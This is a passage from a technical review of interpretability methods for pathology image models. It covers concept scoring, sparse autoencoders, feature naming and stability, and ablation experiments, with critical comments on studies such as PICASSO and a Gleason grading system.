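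A tile's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings: the sum of the products of their matching numbers, after scaling each embedding to length 1. For a tile embedding of (0.6, 0.8) and a text embedding of (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An attention-based model chooses 20 tiles, and a second model adds up their concept scores:

contribution of a concept = its weight × its attention × the sum of its scores on the 20 tiles

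The contributions and a constant add up to the slide's logit. The table gives AUROCs for lymph node metastases (CAMELYON16) and prostate cancer (PANDA).

| Model | CAMELYON16 | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Image features only | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Concepts only | 0.688 | 0.955 |

On the lymph node slides, concepts alone did poorly, so the full model depends heavily on the tiles that the image features select, and the concept scores don't explain that selection. Some concepts also explain little, such as "tumor cells" in the list for detecting tumours.

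The authors checked the concept scores after noticing in a preliminary experiment that tiles full of fat cells scored high for "fibrous tissue". For each concept, they asked a pathologist to look at five high-scoring tiles from tumour regions, and they removed the concepts that did not match their tiles. This check can reveal that CONCH gives high scores to the wrong tissue, but not that it often misses a concept that is present, because the pathologist saw no low-scoring tiles.

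In a second check, three pathologists each chose the five most important concepts for ten slides from each dataset. On average, their choices matched 49% of the model's top five on the lymph node slides and 36% on the prostate slides. The pathologists agreed with one another on 62% and 49% of their choices, respectively. Picking five concepts at random from the lists of 13 and 14 would give 38% and 36% agreement, so the model did no better than chance on the prostate slides. Even good agreement would show only that the explanations are plausible to pathologists.

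The pathologists also said whether they accepted the model's diagnosis. For each of the four misclassified slides, at least two pathologists doubted the diagnosis. This is encouraging, but they saw only the selected tiles and the list of concepts, not how much each concept had contributed, so their doubts may have come from the tiles.

Neither check covers leakage, although the model uses exact similarity scores, which leaked strongly in the test on everyday images. A further test would be to retrain the model with unrelated phrases in place of the concepts. If it stayed just as accurate, the concept names would explain little about its predictions.

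Work from 2026 has moved towards concepts that a network learns without names. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) reuses GleasonXAI's annotations to name some of these concepts afterwards. It also describes ProtoMIL, a whole-slide classifier from the same year that lets users change such concepts.

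## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without a prepared list. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from a foundation model's embeddings, and people or software name the directions afterwards. This saves the work of labelling images for every concept and can reveal features that nobody thought to list. But training only rewards accurate reconstruction of the embeddings, so a direction may not match anything a pathologist would recognise.

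### Why one number can have several meanings

Suppose a foundation model represents each tile with only two numbers but has learned to recognise three things: lymphocytes, mucus and tissue folds. There are too few numbers for each to have its own, so the model can represent each as a direction instead: (1, 0) for lymphocytes, (0, 1) for mucus and (0.6, 0.8) for folds. A tile with a fold of strength 5 and nothing else then has the embedding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Anyone who read the two numbers separately would wrongly conclude that the tile contains lymphocytes and mucus.

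Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they may have to represent even more features. A number is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it has a single meaning. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) cites evidence that single units in neural networks are often polysemantic because networks store features in overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are present at once.

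### Encoding, selecting and decoding

The autoencoder processes each embedding *h* in four steps:

1. Encode: compute a score for every direction in the dictionary.
2. Keep the *k* largest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Decode: multiply each direction by its remaining score and add up the results.
4. Measure the squared difference between the result and the original embedding.

In symbols,

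*u* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*))

*ĥ* = *u*₁*d*₁ + *u*₂*d*₂ + … + *u*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the directions, *u*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, *W* contains the weights used to compute the scores, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, *W* and *b* to reduce the average error over many embeddings. The foundation model doesn't change.

In an example with the embedding (3, 4), *k* = 1 and *b* = 0, the three directions above also serve as the scoring weights. Each score is then the sum of the products of matching numbers in the embedding and the direction. For the third direction, it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

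| Direction | Score | Embedding rebuilt from this direction alone | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 16 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 4) | 9 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

The autoencoder keeps the third direction, which rebuilds the embedding exactly, so it correctly detects a fold. But a tile with lymphocytes of strength 3, mucus of strength 4 and no fold would have the same embedding, and the autoencoder would detect a fold there too. The method assumes that the description with the fewest features is the right one.

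An older design replaces the limit *k* with a penalty, *λ*(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₘ), which training adds to the error. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used this version on prostate tissue. In the example, the penalty is 5*λ* for describing the embedding as a fold and 7*λ* for describing it as lymphocytes and mucus, so this design also favours the fold. The penalty shrinks the activations as well. With *λ* = 1, the error plus the penalty is lowest when the fold activation is 4.5 instead of 5.

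A fixed *k* gives a nearly empty tile as many features as a complicated one. *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders* (Tamura, Zhang and colleagues) uses a variant that keeps an average of *k* features per tile across a batch, so complicated tiles can use more. When features stop activating, it trains them to represent what the active ones miss.

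A dictionary usually has many more features than an embedding has numbers. mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, a published autoencoder for bowel tissue, has 49,152 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers and keeps 250 active on each tile. That is about 0.5% of the dictionary, but far too many for a pathologist to read through.

### What a good reconstruction shows

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a foundation model for biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. As a control, they also used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and number of active features for each model.

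*R*² measures the share of the variation in the embeddings that a dictionary reproduces. Depending on the settings, BiomedParse's dictionaries scored 0.890–0.941 and DINOv3's 0.649–0.841. The random network's scored up to 0.915, yet its AUROC for recognising anatomy was only 0.606–0.651, compared with about 0.91 for the full embeddings of either trained model. A dictionary can therefore rebuild embeddings accurately even when they contain little useful information.

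Ten features kept 87.8% of the full embedding's AUROC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages look high partly because random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. If they are plain ratios, guessing would keep 55%, and the ten-feature AUROCs were about 0.80 and 0.75. The study excluded diseased cases, so it shows that a few features can describe much of normal anatomy but provides no evidence about disease.

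To find features with a single meaning, Wesp and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each feature most and multiplied two numbers:

score = coherence × specificity

Coherence is the average overlap between the sets of organs in each pair of images, calculated like the IoU. Specificity is 1 when the images show only one organ and falls towards 0 as they spread evenly over all 121 organ labels. If all ten images show only the liver, the feature scores 1. If all ten show the same 11 organs, coherence is still 1, but specificity is 1 − log 11 / log 121 = 0.5, so the score is 0.5. A feature that clearly represents "upper abdomen" therefore gets a lower score, and the measure cannot detect a feature for a metal implant.

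Depending on the settings, the average score of the ten best features was 0.356–0.714 for DINOv3, 0.036–0.394 for BiomedParse and 0.038–0.202 for the random network used as a control. A network evidently does not need training on biomedical images to have features that correspond to organs. Some of BiomedParse's dictionaries were no better by this measure than those of the random network.

### Names from example images and expert review

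The simplest way to name a feature is to look at the tiles that activate it most. If they all show plasma cells, a type of immune cell, that becomes the name. But those tiles may also share a stain or come from the same hospital, and the feature may respond more weakly to something else. For example, a feature whose top 20 tiles show mucus could respond half as strongly to fat in thousands of other tiles. Looking at tiles from the whole range of activations, including zero, would help catch a wrong name.

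In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) evaluated a dictionary of 49,152 features trained on the foundation model UNI's embeddings of bowel tissue. Two blinded pathologists reviewed panels of images, one panel for each feature, and judged 82% of the panels to have a single meaning.

The pathologists' judgments also tested Histoscope's automatic labels. The tool ranks features by how selectively they respond to one diagnosis, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The pathologists agreed that all 50 features it had labelled monosemantic had one meaning. But they said the same of 32 of the 38 it had labelled polysemantic, mostly because these captured a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnoses. Selectivity for a diagnosis is therefore a poor test of whether a feature has one meaning. The pathologists found one meaning in 82 of these 88 features, or 93%, so the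 overall figure of 82% must include other panels.

Expert review measures whether the interpretation of a feature is plausible. People can find a theme in almost any small set of similar images, and asking reviewers to interpret panels of randomly grouped tiles would show how often this happens. Even when reviewers agree that a panel shows a single pattern, the feature may not respond every time that pattern is present.

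### Names from cell counts and other labels

Correlating a feature's activation with a measurement is less subjective. In *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2024, revised 2025), Le and colleagues found single features that correlated strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes. The correlations also appeared in a dataset from a different source. A model trained on everyday photographs had no such features.

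The two studies looked for different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with those for DINOv3. A general-purpose model can represent the differences in outline and position that distinguish organs, but its training may not have required it to learn the details that distinguish one immune cell from another.

A feature named by correlation can still get the wrong name. Plasma cells and lymphocytes often gather in the same inflamed tissue, so a feature for general inflammation would correlate with the counts of both cell types. Tiles with many cells of one type and few of the other would distinguish these possibilities. If software counts the cells, its errors carry over into the names. Le and colleagues conclude that more work is needed to reach a single meaning for every feature.

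They also examined technical artefacts by comparing features from different depths of the foundation model, and found that the model became more robust to scanner type in its later layers. A robust model may still encode this information, since PANDA-PLUS-Bench could identify the medical centre from the embeddings of most foundation models it covered.

Witte and colleagues looked for scanner-related features. They used 8,141 samples of prostate tissue, each digitised under two protocols, and converted embeddings of 768 numbers into 3,840 features. After averaging each feature over an image's tiles, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the protocols and considered the features with the largest weights technical. Because the same tissue appears under both protocols, a difference in disease cannot explain the result. Large weights are only a rough guide, because a feature with small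 activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and the classifier may divide the weight among similar features.

A label for the whole slide can also help to name features. Tamura and colleagues took each feature's highest activation on any tile of a slide and compared slides with and without tumour:

*t* = (mean with tumour − mean without tumour) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s*² is the variance and *n* the number of slides in each group. They kept the single feature with the smallest p-value, used it to find tumour tiles, and described the results as competitive. A feature's activation has the same scale on every slide, which is an advantage over attention weights. But if most of the tumour slides came from one hospital, this method could select a feature for that hospital's stain. Taking the maximum also makes the choice sensitive to a single odd tile and ignores how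 much of the slide shows the feature.

Existing outlines of tissue features are more precise than slide labels, so Zafeiriou and colleagues could reuse those from GleasonXAI. But these outlines provide no name for a feature that the annotators did not consider.

### Names from language models

Software can name the features in dictionaries that have thousands of them. Wesp and colleagues did this for the 100 features with the highest organ scores in each foundation model's best dictionary. For each feature, they took the 20 images that activated it most and chose the five least alike. MedGemma, a language model that can also process images, wrote a description from these five images and their records, which included the scan type, the anatomy and the patient's age and sex.

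A second run of MedGemma received the same five images and ranked five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with an expected 20 of 100 from guessing.

This test is easier than it looks. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so the judge may only have had to tell a CT image of the abdomen from an MRI image of the spine. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so it could make the same mistake twice. Most importantly, the judge saw the same five images the description was written from, so a good rank shows that the description fits those images, not that it predicts when the feature will activate.

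Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test on text. For each feature, a judge read a description and predicted which of 200 passages activated the feature, when half of them did. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same test would work on image tiles.

Feature descriptions can also make a collection of images searchable. Wesp and colleagues asked for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, and a language model picked the features whose descriptions matched the request. The search found the right part of the body with DINOv3's features but returned chest images with BiomedParse's. Neither version matched the patient's age. A single query is little evidence of how often such a search would work.

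### A test against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues compared dictionaries with concepts that people had already marked in images. The images were photographs of birds, with labels such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with labeled objects. None were medical, so the results are at most a guide to what might happen with tissue.

The first part of the test counts a feature as present if its activation is above zero and calculates how well its presence matches a label:

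*F*₁ = 2 × images with both / (images with the feature + images with the label)

If a feature is active in 50 images, the label applies to 40 images, and 30 images have both, *F*₁ is (2 × 30)/(50 + 40) ≈ 0.67. A concept may be divided among several features, so the researchers also allowed groups of up to three, which matched the labels better than single features did.

A match may still come from something that usually accompanies the concept. For the second part, the researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differed in only one attribute, for example the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. They checked the edits with software and by hand. The score is

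average change in features for the added concept − average change in features for the removed concept

Suppose the features for "striped" switch on in 60% of the pairs and off in none, while the features for "plain" switch off in 30% and on in none. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. Dictionaries with random weights scored close to 0, but an existing measure of monosemanticity barely distinguished trained dictionaries from random ones.

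The tested dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 features. Larger ones often matched the labels better, partly because they offered more features to choose from, but beyond a moderate size most responded less reliably to the edits. This contrast was sharpest for the version with a fixed *k* on the bird photographs, whose match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features while its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. No dictionary matched the bird labels nearly as well as a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings and labels, so the embeddings evidently contained information about these concepts that the dictionaries did not isolate.

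The largest of these dictionaries is one-twelfth the size of Histoscope's. Histoscope's isn't necessarily too large, since tissue may need more features than birds do. But choosing a dictionary by how well its features match known labels could favour one that is too large. Repeating the test in pathology would require pairs of tiles that differ in only one feature.

### Different runs and different dictionaries

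A name is of limited use if the feature disappears when the autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as the same feature if comparing directions and comparing scoring weights both produced that pair, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By the similarity threshold alone, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would match (0, 1), with a similarity of 0.8, but not (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.6.

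In a small language model, 42% of 32,768 features appeared in both dictionaries. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30% did. Even with nine dictionaries of the small model, about 35% of one dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature with a convincing name may still not appear in another dictionary. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The older version with a penalty was more stable than the version with a fixed *k*.

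More data helps, but good reconstruction doesn't show that there is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for a language model with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched by a strict standard. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

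How much this instability matters depends on how the features are used. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that different runs capture much the same information with different directions. In the three-direction example, "fold of strength 5" and "lymphocytes of strength 3 plus mucus of strength 4" rebuild the same embedding perfectly. Either works for compressing the embedding, but they are different claims about the tissue, so a researcher who wants to use a feature as a biomarker should check that it also appears in other runs.

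### Features that split or merge

The size of the dictionary also changes what counts as a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for two language models, including eight for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. The researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the error. A feature that lowered the error added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it mostly repeated what was already there.

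Both kinds occurred. Some of the repeated features were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary. In pathology, a "lymphocytes" feature might split into "lymphocytes inside a tumour" and "lymphocytes at its edge".

Some features in the larger dictionary combined several features from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain why using an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every combination with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active at a time. Because training rewards using few features, it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if colour and shape are unrelated. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that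 included "scientist" and "Germany".

A related problem is that a zero activation may not mean a concept is absent. Klotz and colleagues describe how a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one does. A feature that seems to represent "lymphocytes", judging by its top tiles, could be inactive wherever a feature for "lymphocytes inside a tumour" is active. Counting the general feature's active tiles would then miss the lymphocytes that matter most.

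### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a remedy for the instability. An ordinary autoencoder can place a direction anywhere, including far from any real embedding. An archetypal one must build each direction as a weighted average of real data:

*d*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*c*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*c*ₙ

Each direction is a weighted average of the points *c*, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For example, equal weights on the points (0, 2) and (4, 0) give the direction (2, 1). Using every embedding as a point would take too much computation, so the researchers grouped the embeddings into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets the direction differ slightly from the average.

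The study trained dictionaries on DINOv2 embeddings of everyday photographs and compared runs with different random seeds. Stability is the average cosine similarity between features from different runs after pairing them one to one. The table also includes an older method, convex matrix factorisation.

| Method | *R*² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a penalty | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder with a fixed *k* | 0.90 | 0.54 |
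| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The archetypal version was as stable as the older method and reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as the best autoencoder. Some of that stability may be built into the method and unrelated to what the model has learned, as can also happen with heatmaps. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, the weights start from the same values in every run, so runs that share the same cluster centres start from the same dictionary.

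A second experiment gives better evidence that the directions are meaningful. It used collages of four objects to test whether each kind of object had its own feature. Archetypal dictionaries identified the objects with 94–96% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for ordinary autoencoders. These tests also used no medical images, and cells in tissue are rarely as separate as objects in a collage.

### What a classifier takes from the dictionary

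A dictionary describes the embedding, but a classifier may ignore most of the embedding. A foundation model's embedding serves many purposes, so it can contain information about the organ, stain and scanner that a metastasis classifier never uses. Finding a scanner feature in the dictionary shows that the embedding contains this information, but not that the classifier relies on it.

For a linear classifier, *y* = *c* · *h*, the logit divides exactly into three parts:

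*y* = *c* · *b* + Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*c* · *d*ᵢ) + *c* · (*h* − *ĥ*)

The first term is a constant, the second adds up the contributions of the features, and the third comes from the part of the embedding that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. In the example, the fold has an activation of 5 and accounts for the whole embedding. If the classifier's weights are (1, 0), the fold contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3. If they are (4, −3), it contributes 5 × (2.4 − 2.4) = 0, so the strongest feature on the tile has no effect on the prediction.

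The part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also affect the prediction. Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), still with *k* = 1. The autoencoder reconstructs (3, 4) as (0, 4) and loses (3, 0). A classifier with weights (1, 0) has a logit of 3, all from the lost part, so the active feature can't explain the prediction, however well it is named. An *R*² of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that the missing tenth of the variance is unimportant to the classifier.

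Fel and colleagues measured how closely dictionaries align with real classifiers by finding, for each type of object, the dictionary direction most similar to the classifier's weights. A score of 1 means perfect alignment. For one convolutional network, ordinary dictionaries averaged about 0.17 with either 512 or 32,000 features, while a relaxed archetypal dictionary reached 0.56 at the largest size. A low score means that no single feature closely matches the classifier's weights for that object, though the classifier may still use many of the dictionary's features in combination.

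In nonlinear classifiers, including most attention-based models for whole slides, a feature's effect also depends on which other features are present. Researchers therefore cannot calculate its contribution from its activation and direction alone, and have to change the feature and run the classifier again.

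## Removing concepts to see what the prediction depends on

Ablation is the simplest way to change a feature. The researcher sets its activation to zero, runs the classifier again and compares the two predictions. With a sparse autoencoder, this usually takes five steps:

1. Encode the embedding as a list of concept activations.
2. Rank the active concepts by how much they contribute to the prediction.
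3. Set one or more of them to zero.
4. Decode the remaining activations into a new embedding.
5. Run the unchanged classifier on the new embedding.

Ranking the concepts saves time, because a tile with 30 active concepts has over a billion possible combinations to remove. Integrated gradients can produce the ranking, with concept activations in place of pixels and a tile with no active concepts as the baseline.

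Suppose a linear tumour classifier has a constant of −1 and a tile has four active concepts:

| Concept | Contribution to the logit | Logit without it | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged nuclei | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Sheets of tumour cells | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Lymphocytes | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Tissue fold | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

With all four concepts, the logit is 1 and the probability of tumour is 0.73. Removing either of the first two changes the prediction to "normal". Removing the fold raises the probability of tumour, so the classifier uses folds as evidence against a tumour, which is probably a shortcut.

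Removing a concept can show whether a prediction depends on it, which a correlation cannot. If one laboratory supplied most of the tumour slides, a concept for its stain would correlate strongly with the prediction even if the classifier gave it no weight. In that case, setting the stain concept to zero would leave every prediction unchanged.

The difference also matters for choosing which features to study. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared linear probes, which read information from a network's features, with estimates of the effect of ablation. In about a third of the selected cases in GPT-2 and the Gemma language models, the probe implied almost no change, but the estimated effect of ablation was not negligible.

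### Why removal needs a control

Setting any active feature to zero changes the embedding, which may alter the classifier's prediction regardless of which concept the feature represents. Researchers therefore also remove random features and check whether removing the chosen ones has a larger effect. The two sets should have the same number of features, and those features should be active equally often and about equally strongly. Otherwise, the chosen features may have a larger effect only because removing them changes the embedding more.

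*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used such a control on language models. It tested only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. On one task, removing five selected features lowered accuracy to 95.7%. Removing five random features of similar frequency and strength lowered it to 98.3% on average over 20 trials. About 1.7 of the 4.3 percentage points lost were therefore not specific to the selected features.

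Another check is whether the removal affects only what it should. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this on artificial data with known features:

specificity of an ablation = drop in the intended feature / average change in all the other features

A ratio near 1 means the removal damaged everything about equally. In the artificial data, the researchers knew which features should stay the same. A pathologist could do a similar check by removing a concept for mucus and seeing whether the predicted lymphocyte count also changes.

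### PICASSO and the tumour classifier

Kim and colleagues built PICASSO, a sparse autoencoder for the pathology foundation model Virchow2. They cut 11,603 slides from 32 cancer types into 153.9 million tiles and trained it on 80% of them. PICASSO represents each tile's embedding of 1,280 numbers using exactly 30 active concepts from a dictionary of 40,960. About 10,000 concepts are active on more than 0.1% of tiles.

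With 30 active concepts, the dictionary reproduces over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. When Kim and colleagues ran several classifiers on the reconstructed embeddings, the predicted probabilities barely changed. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was below 0.01. For a yes-or-no classifier, changing the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.85 gives a divergence of about 0.01.

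They then tested a classifier that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They took 1,000 samples that it had classified as tumour, ranked the concepts by integrated gradients and removed them from the top down. Removing only the top five concepts changed the prediction to "normal" in more than 80% of the samples.

Some of this result follows from the method. The concepts that most favour "tumour" are removed first, so the output should fall. If the classifier also classifies an embedding with no active concepts as normal, removing all 30 would flip every sample. The new finding is that removing five is usually enough, so the evidence on a typical tile is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary.

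How impressive this result is depends on the control, which Kim and colleagues describe only as disabling concepts "in a random order". They don't specify whether the random concepts came from the 30 active ones or from the whole dictionary of 40,960. Disabling a concept that is already at zero changes nothing, and five concepts drawn from the whole dictionary would include an active one only about once in 270 draws (5 × 30/40,960 ≈ 0.004). Such a control would almost never change the embedding, so removing any active concept would have a larger effect. Drawing the five from the active 30 would make the comparison much fairer, and matching them for strength would improve it further.

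Tiles that strongly activate the most influential concept show cords and sheets of large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, which is reassuring because pathologists also look for these features. The next most influential concept responds to a mixture of cancer cells and lymphocytes, so removing it doesn't show which of the two the prediction depends on.

Kim and colleagues also compared the concepts with gene activity measured at 18,582 spots on lymph node tissue. The cancer-cell concept correlated most strongly with PIGR, a gene involved in transporting antibodies across epithelial tissue (*r* = 0.49). The mixed concept correlated with a standard marker of B cells, a type of lymphocyte. These results support the names given to the concepts, but the spots came from only four tissue samples, and neighbouring spots are not independent.

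### A planted tissue fold

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues deliberately biased the training data, so they knew what the classifier was relying on. They trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. Sensitivity, the share of tumour samples that the classifier detected, averaged 0.990 on data with the original correlation and 0.612 on data with the reversed one, across ten splits of the data.

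To find the fold concepts, the researchers labelled 1,000 tiles with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones by hand and trained a sparse linear classifier to separate them. They then increased the value of each candidate concept and checked whether a fold appeared in an image generated from the new embedding. Setting the five concepts that passed this check to zero during testing, without retraining the tumour classifier, raised its sensitivity from 0.612 to 0.950. At that sensitivity, it would miss 50 of every 1,000 tumour samples instead of 388.

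This is the study's clearest evidence that a concept can reveal what a classifier depends on. The recovery is also too large to attribute to general damage to the embedding, which would be unlikely to make the classifier more accurate on tumours.

It's less clear that the removal repaired the classifier. The classifier had learned from biased training data that a fold means normal tissue, so removing fold concepts pushes its predictions towards "tumour". High sensitivity alone doesn't show a repair, because a classifier that called every sample tumour would have a sensitivity of 1. Kim and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this test. False alarms are a real risk because the normal samples had no folds. The classifier had learned to associate fold-free tissue with tumours, and removing fold concepts from a fold-free sample changes nothing.

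The method also needed someone to suspect folds and label examples of them. Once the shortcut was known, the dictionary made it possible to correct it, but the experiment did not test whether a developer would have found the shortcut by looking through the concepts.

### EGFR mutations and hobnail cells

Kim and colleagues applied the same ranking to a classifier of EGFR mutations in lung cancer, and the two most influential concepts both showed hobnailing. Across 530 patients, their activations correlated with the mutation at *r* = 0.189 and *r* = 0.330. Both correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but each concept alone accounts for only about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status (*r*²), so neither could replace a genetic test.

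Kim and colleagues describe hobnailing as a previously unrecognised sign of EGFR mutations, but *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* (2015) had already reported an association between hobnail cells and the mutation in 72 surgically removed lung tumours, 35 of which had the mutation. PICASSO therefore seems to have rediscovered a known link. This supports the method, because the earlier study found the same feature in different patients by ordinary microscopy, but it weakens the case that PICASSO can find new biomarkers.

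The evidence is also less direct than for the tumour classifier. Kim and colleagues ranked the concepts and measured correlations, but they do not report removing hobnailing and counting how many predictions change. The 530 patients came from the same public collection as the training data for the classifier and the dictionary. Kim and colleagues say the finding needs validation in independent groups of patients, and such a study could also test the effect of removing hobnailing.

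### Raising a concept instead of removing it

The same method can also increase a concept's activation. Kim and colleagues raised the activations of lymphocyte concepts in the tumour regions of slides from 76 breast cancer patients, to simulate a treatment that gives patients large numbers of their own immune cells. A survival model then predicted lower risk for the altered slides than for the originals.

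The reported p-value, 4.35 × 10⁻³¹, does not match the reported test statistic. For two groups of 76, *U* = 3,827 gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The difference is still statistically significant, but it describes only the survival model. The model learned that patients with more lymphocytes in their tumours tend to live longer, and it applied this pattern when the number of lymphocytes went up. The result does not show whether adding the cells to a patient would help. Kim and colleagues say that such simulations cannot replace clinical trials and present them as a way to choose hypotheses.

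The survival model was also only moderately accurate. Its concordance index, the chance that it correctly ranks two patients by survival, was 0.705, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

### Named features in Gleason grading

Zafeiriou and colleagues designed a prostate cancer system so that concepts could be removed. Their grading network takes the sparse features directly as input, so nothing has to be decoded after a removal. The dictionary has 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active on each 32-micrometre-wide square of tissue. They trained the dictionary on 4,048 biopsy slides, then adjusted it using the pathologists' outlines from GleasonXAI. This linked 69 features to six tissue patterns, such as cribriform glands. The other 1,979 features have no names, but the grading network can also use them.

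To test whether the network relied on the named features for one Gleason pattern, the researchers set them all to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for size and how often they were active. The last two columns compare the results of removing named and random features on the same 100 slides.

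| Gleason pattern | Features removed | Change, all 506 test slides | Change, 100 slides | Random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

In each row, the named removal had a larger effect than any of the 20 random ones. By rank alone, this gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05, but the gaps are too wide to plausibly be due to chance. This control is much more informative than PICASSO's because its random features were active often enough for their removal to matter.

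The comparison with random features could still be stricter. The named features make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for 42% of the total activation on tumour tissue, compared with 12% elsewhere. Random features that are active as often as the named ones could activate more weakly, or mostly outside the tumour, where removing them would hardly affect the predicted Gleason pattern. Choosing random features that match the named ones in strength and frequency of activation within tumour tissue would rule this out.

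Removing one pattern's features can also cause errors in identifying other patterns. Without the features for well-formed glands, a sign of pattern 3, the network assigned 52% more squares to pattern 4 and 19% more to pattern 5. It seems to use well-formed glands partly as evidence against the more dangerous patterns. This is useful for a pathologist to know, because the network might give too high a grade to a smudged region where the glands are hard to see.

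The name given to a set of features can also mislead. Removing the five features for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumours) eliminated 65% of pattern 5 assignments. This shows that the network depends on these features, but not that it depends on comedonecrosis, because only one of the five responds more selectively to comedonecrosis than to any other concept. Most of the five are also in the set for cords of tumour cells, another sign of pattern 5, because the two signs often occurred together in the pathologists' outlines.

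### Stability and accuracy of the Gleason system

Adding up the named features for a tissue pattern gives a map of where that pattern occurs. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the system seven times to see whether the maps stayed equally accurate. Four runs started from the same dictionary, and three used independently trained dictionaries.

| Map | Named features | AUROC | Range over seven runs |
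|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 |
| Cords | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 |

Five of the maps barely changed in accuracy. The comedonecrosis map changed more, probably because the pathologists marked so little comedonecrosis. Their outlines seem to keep the other named sets consistent, even though separately trained dictionaries often contain different features.

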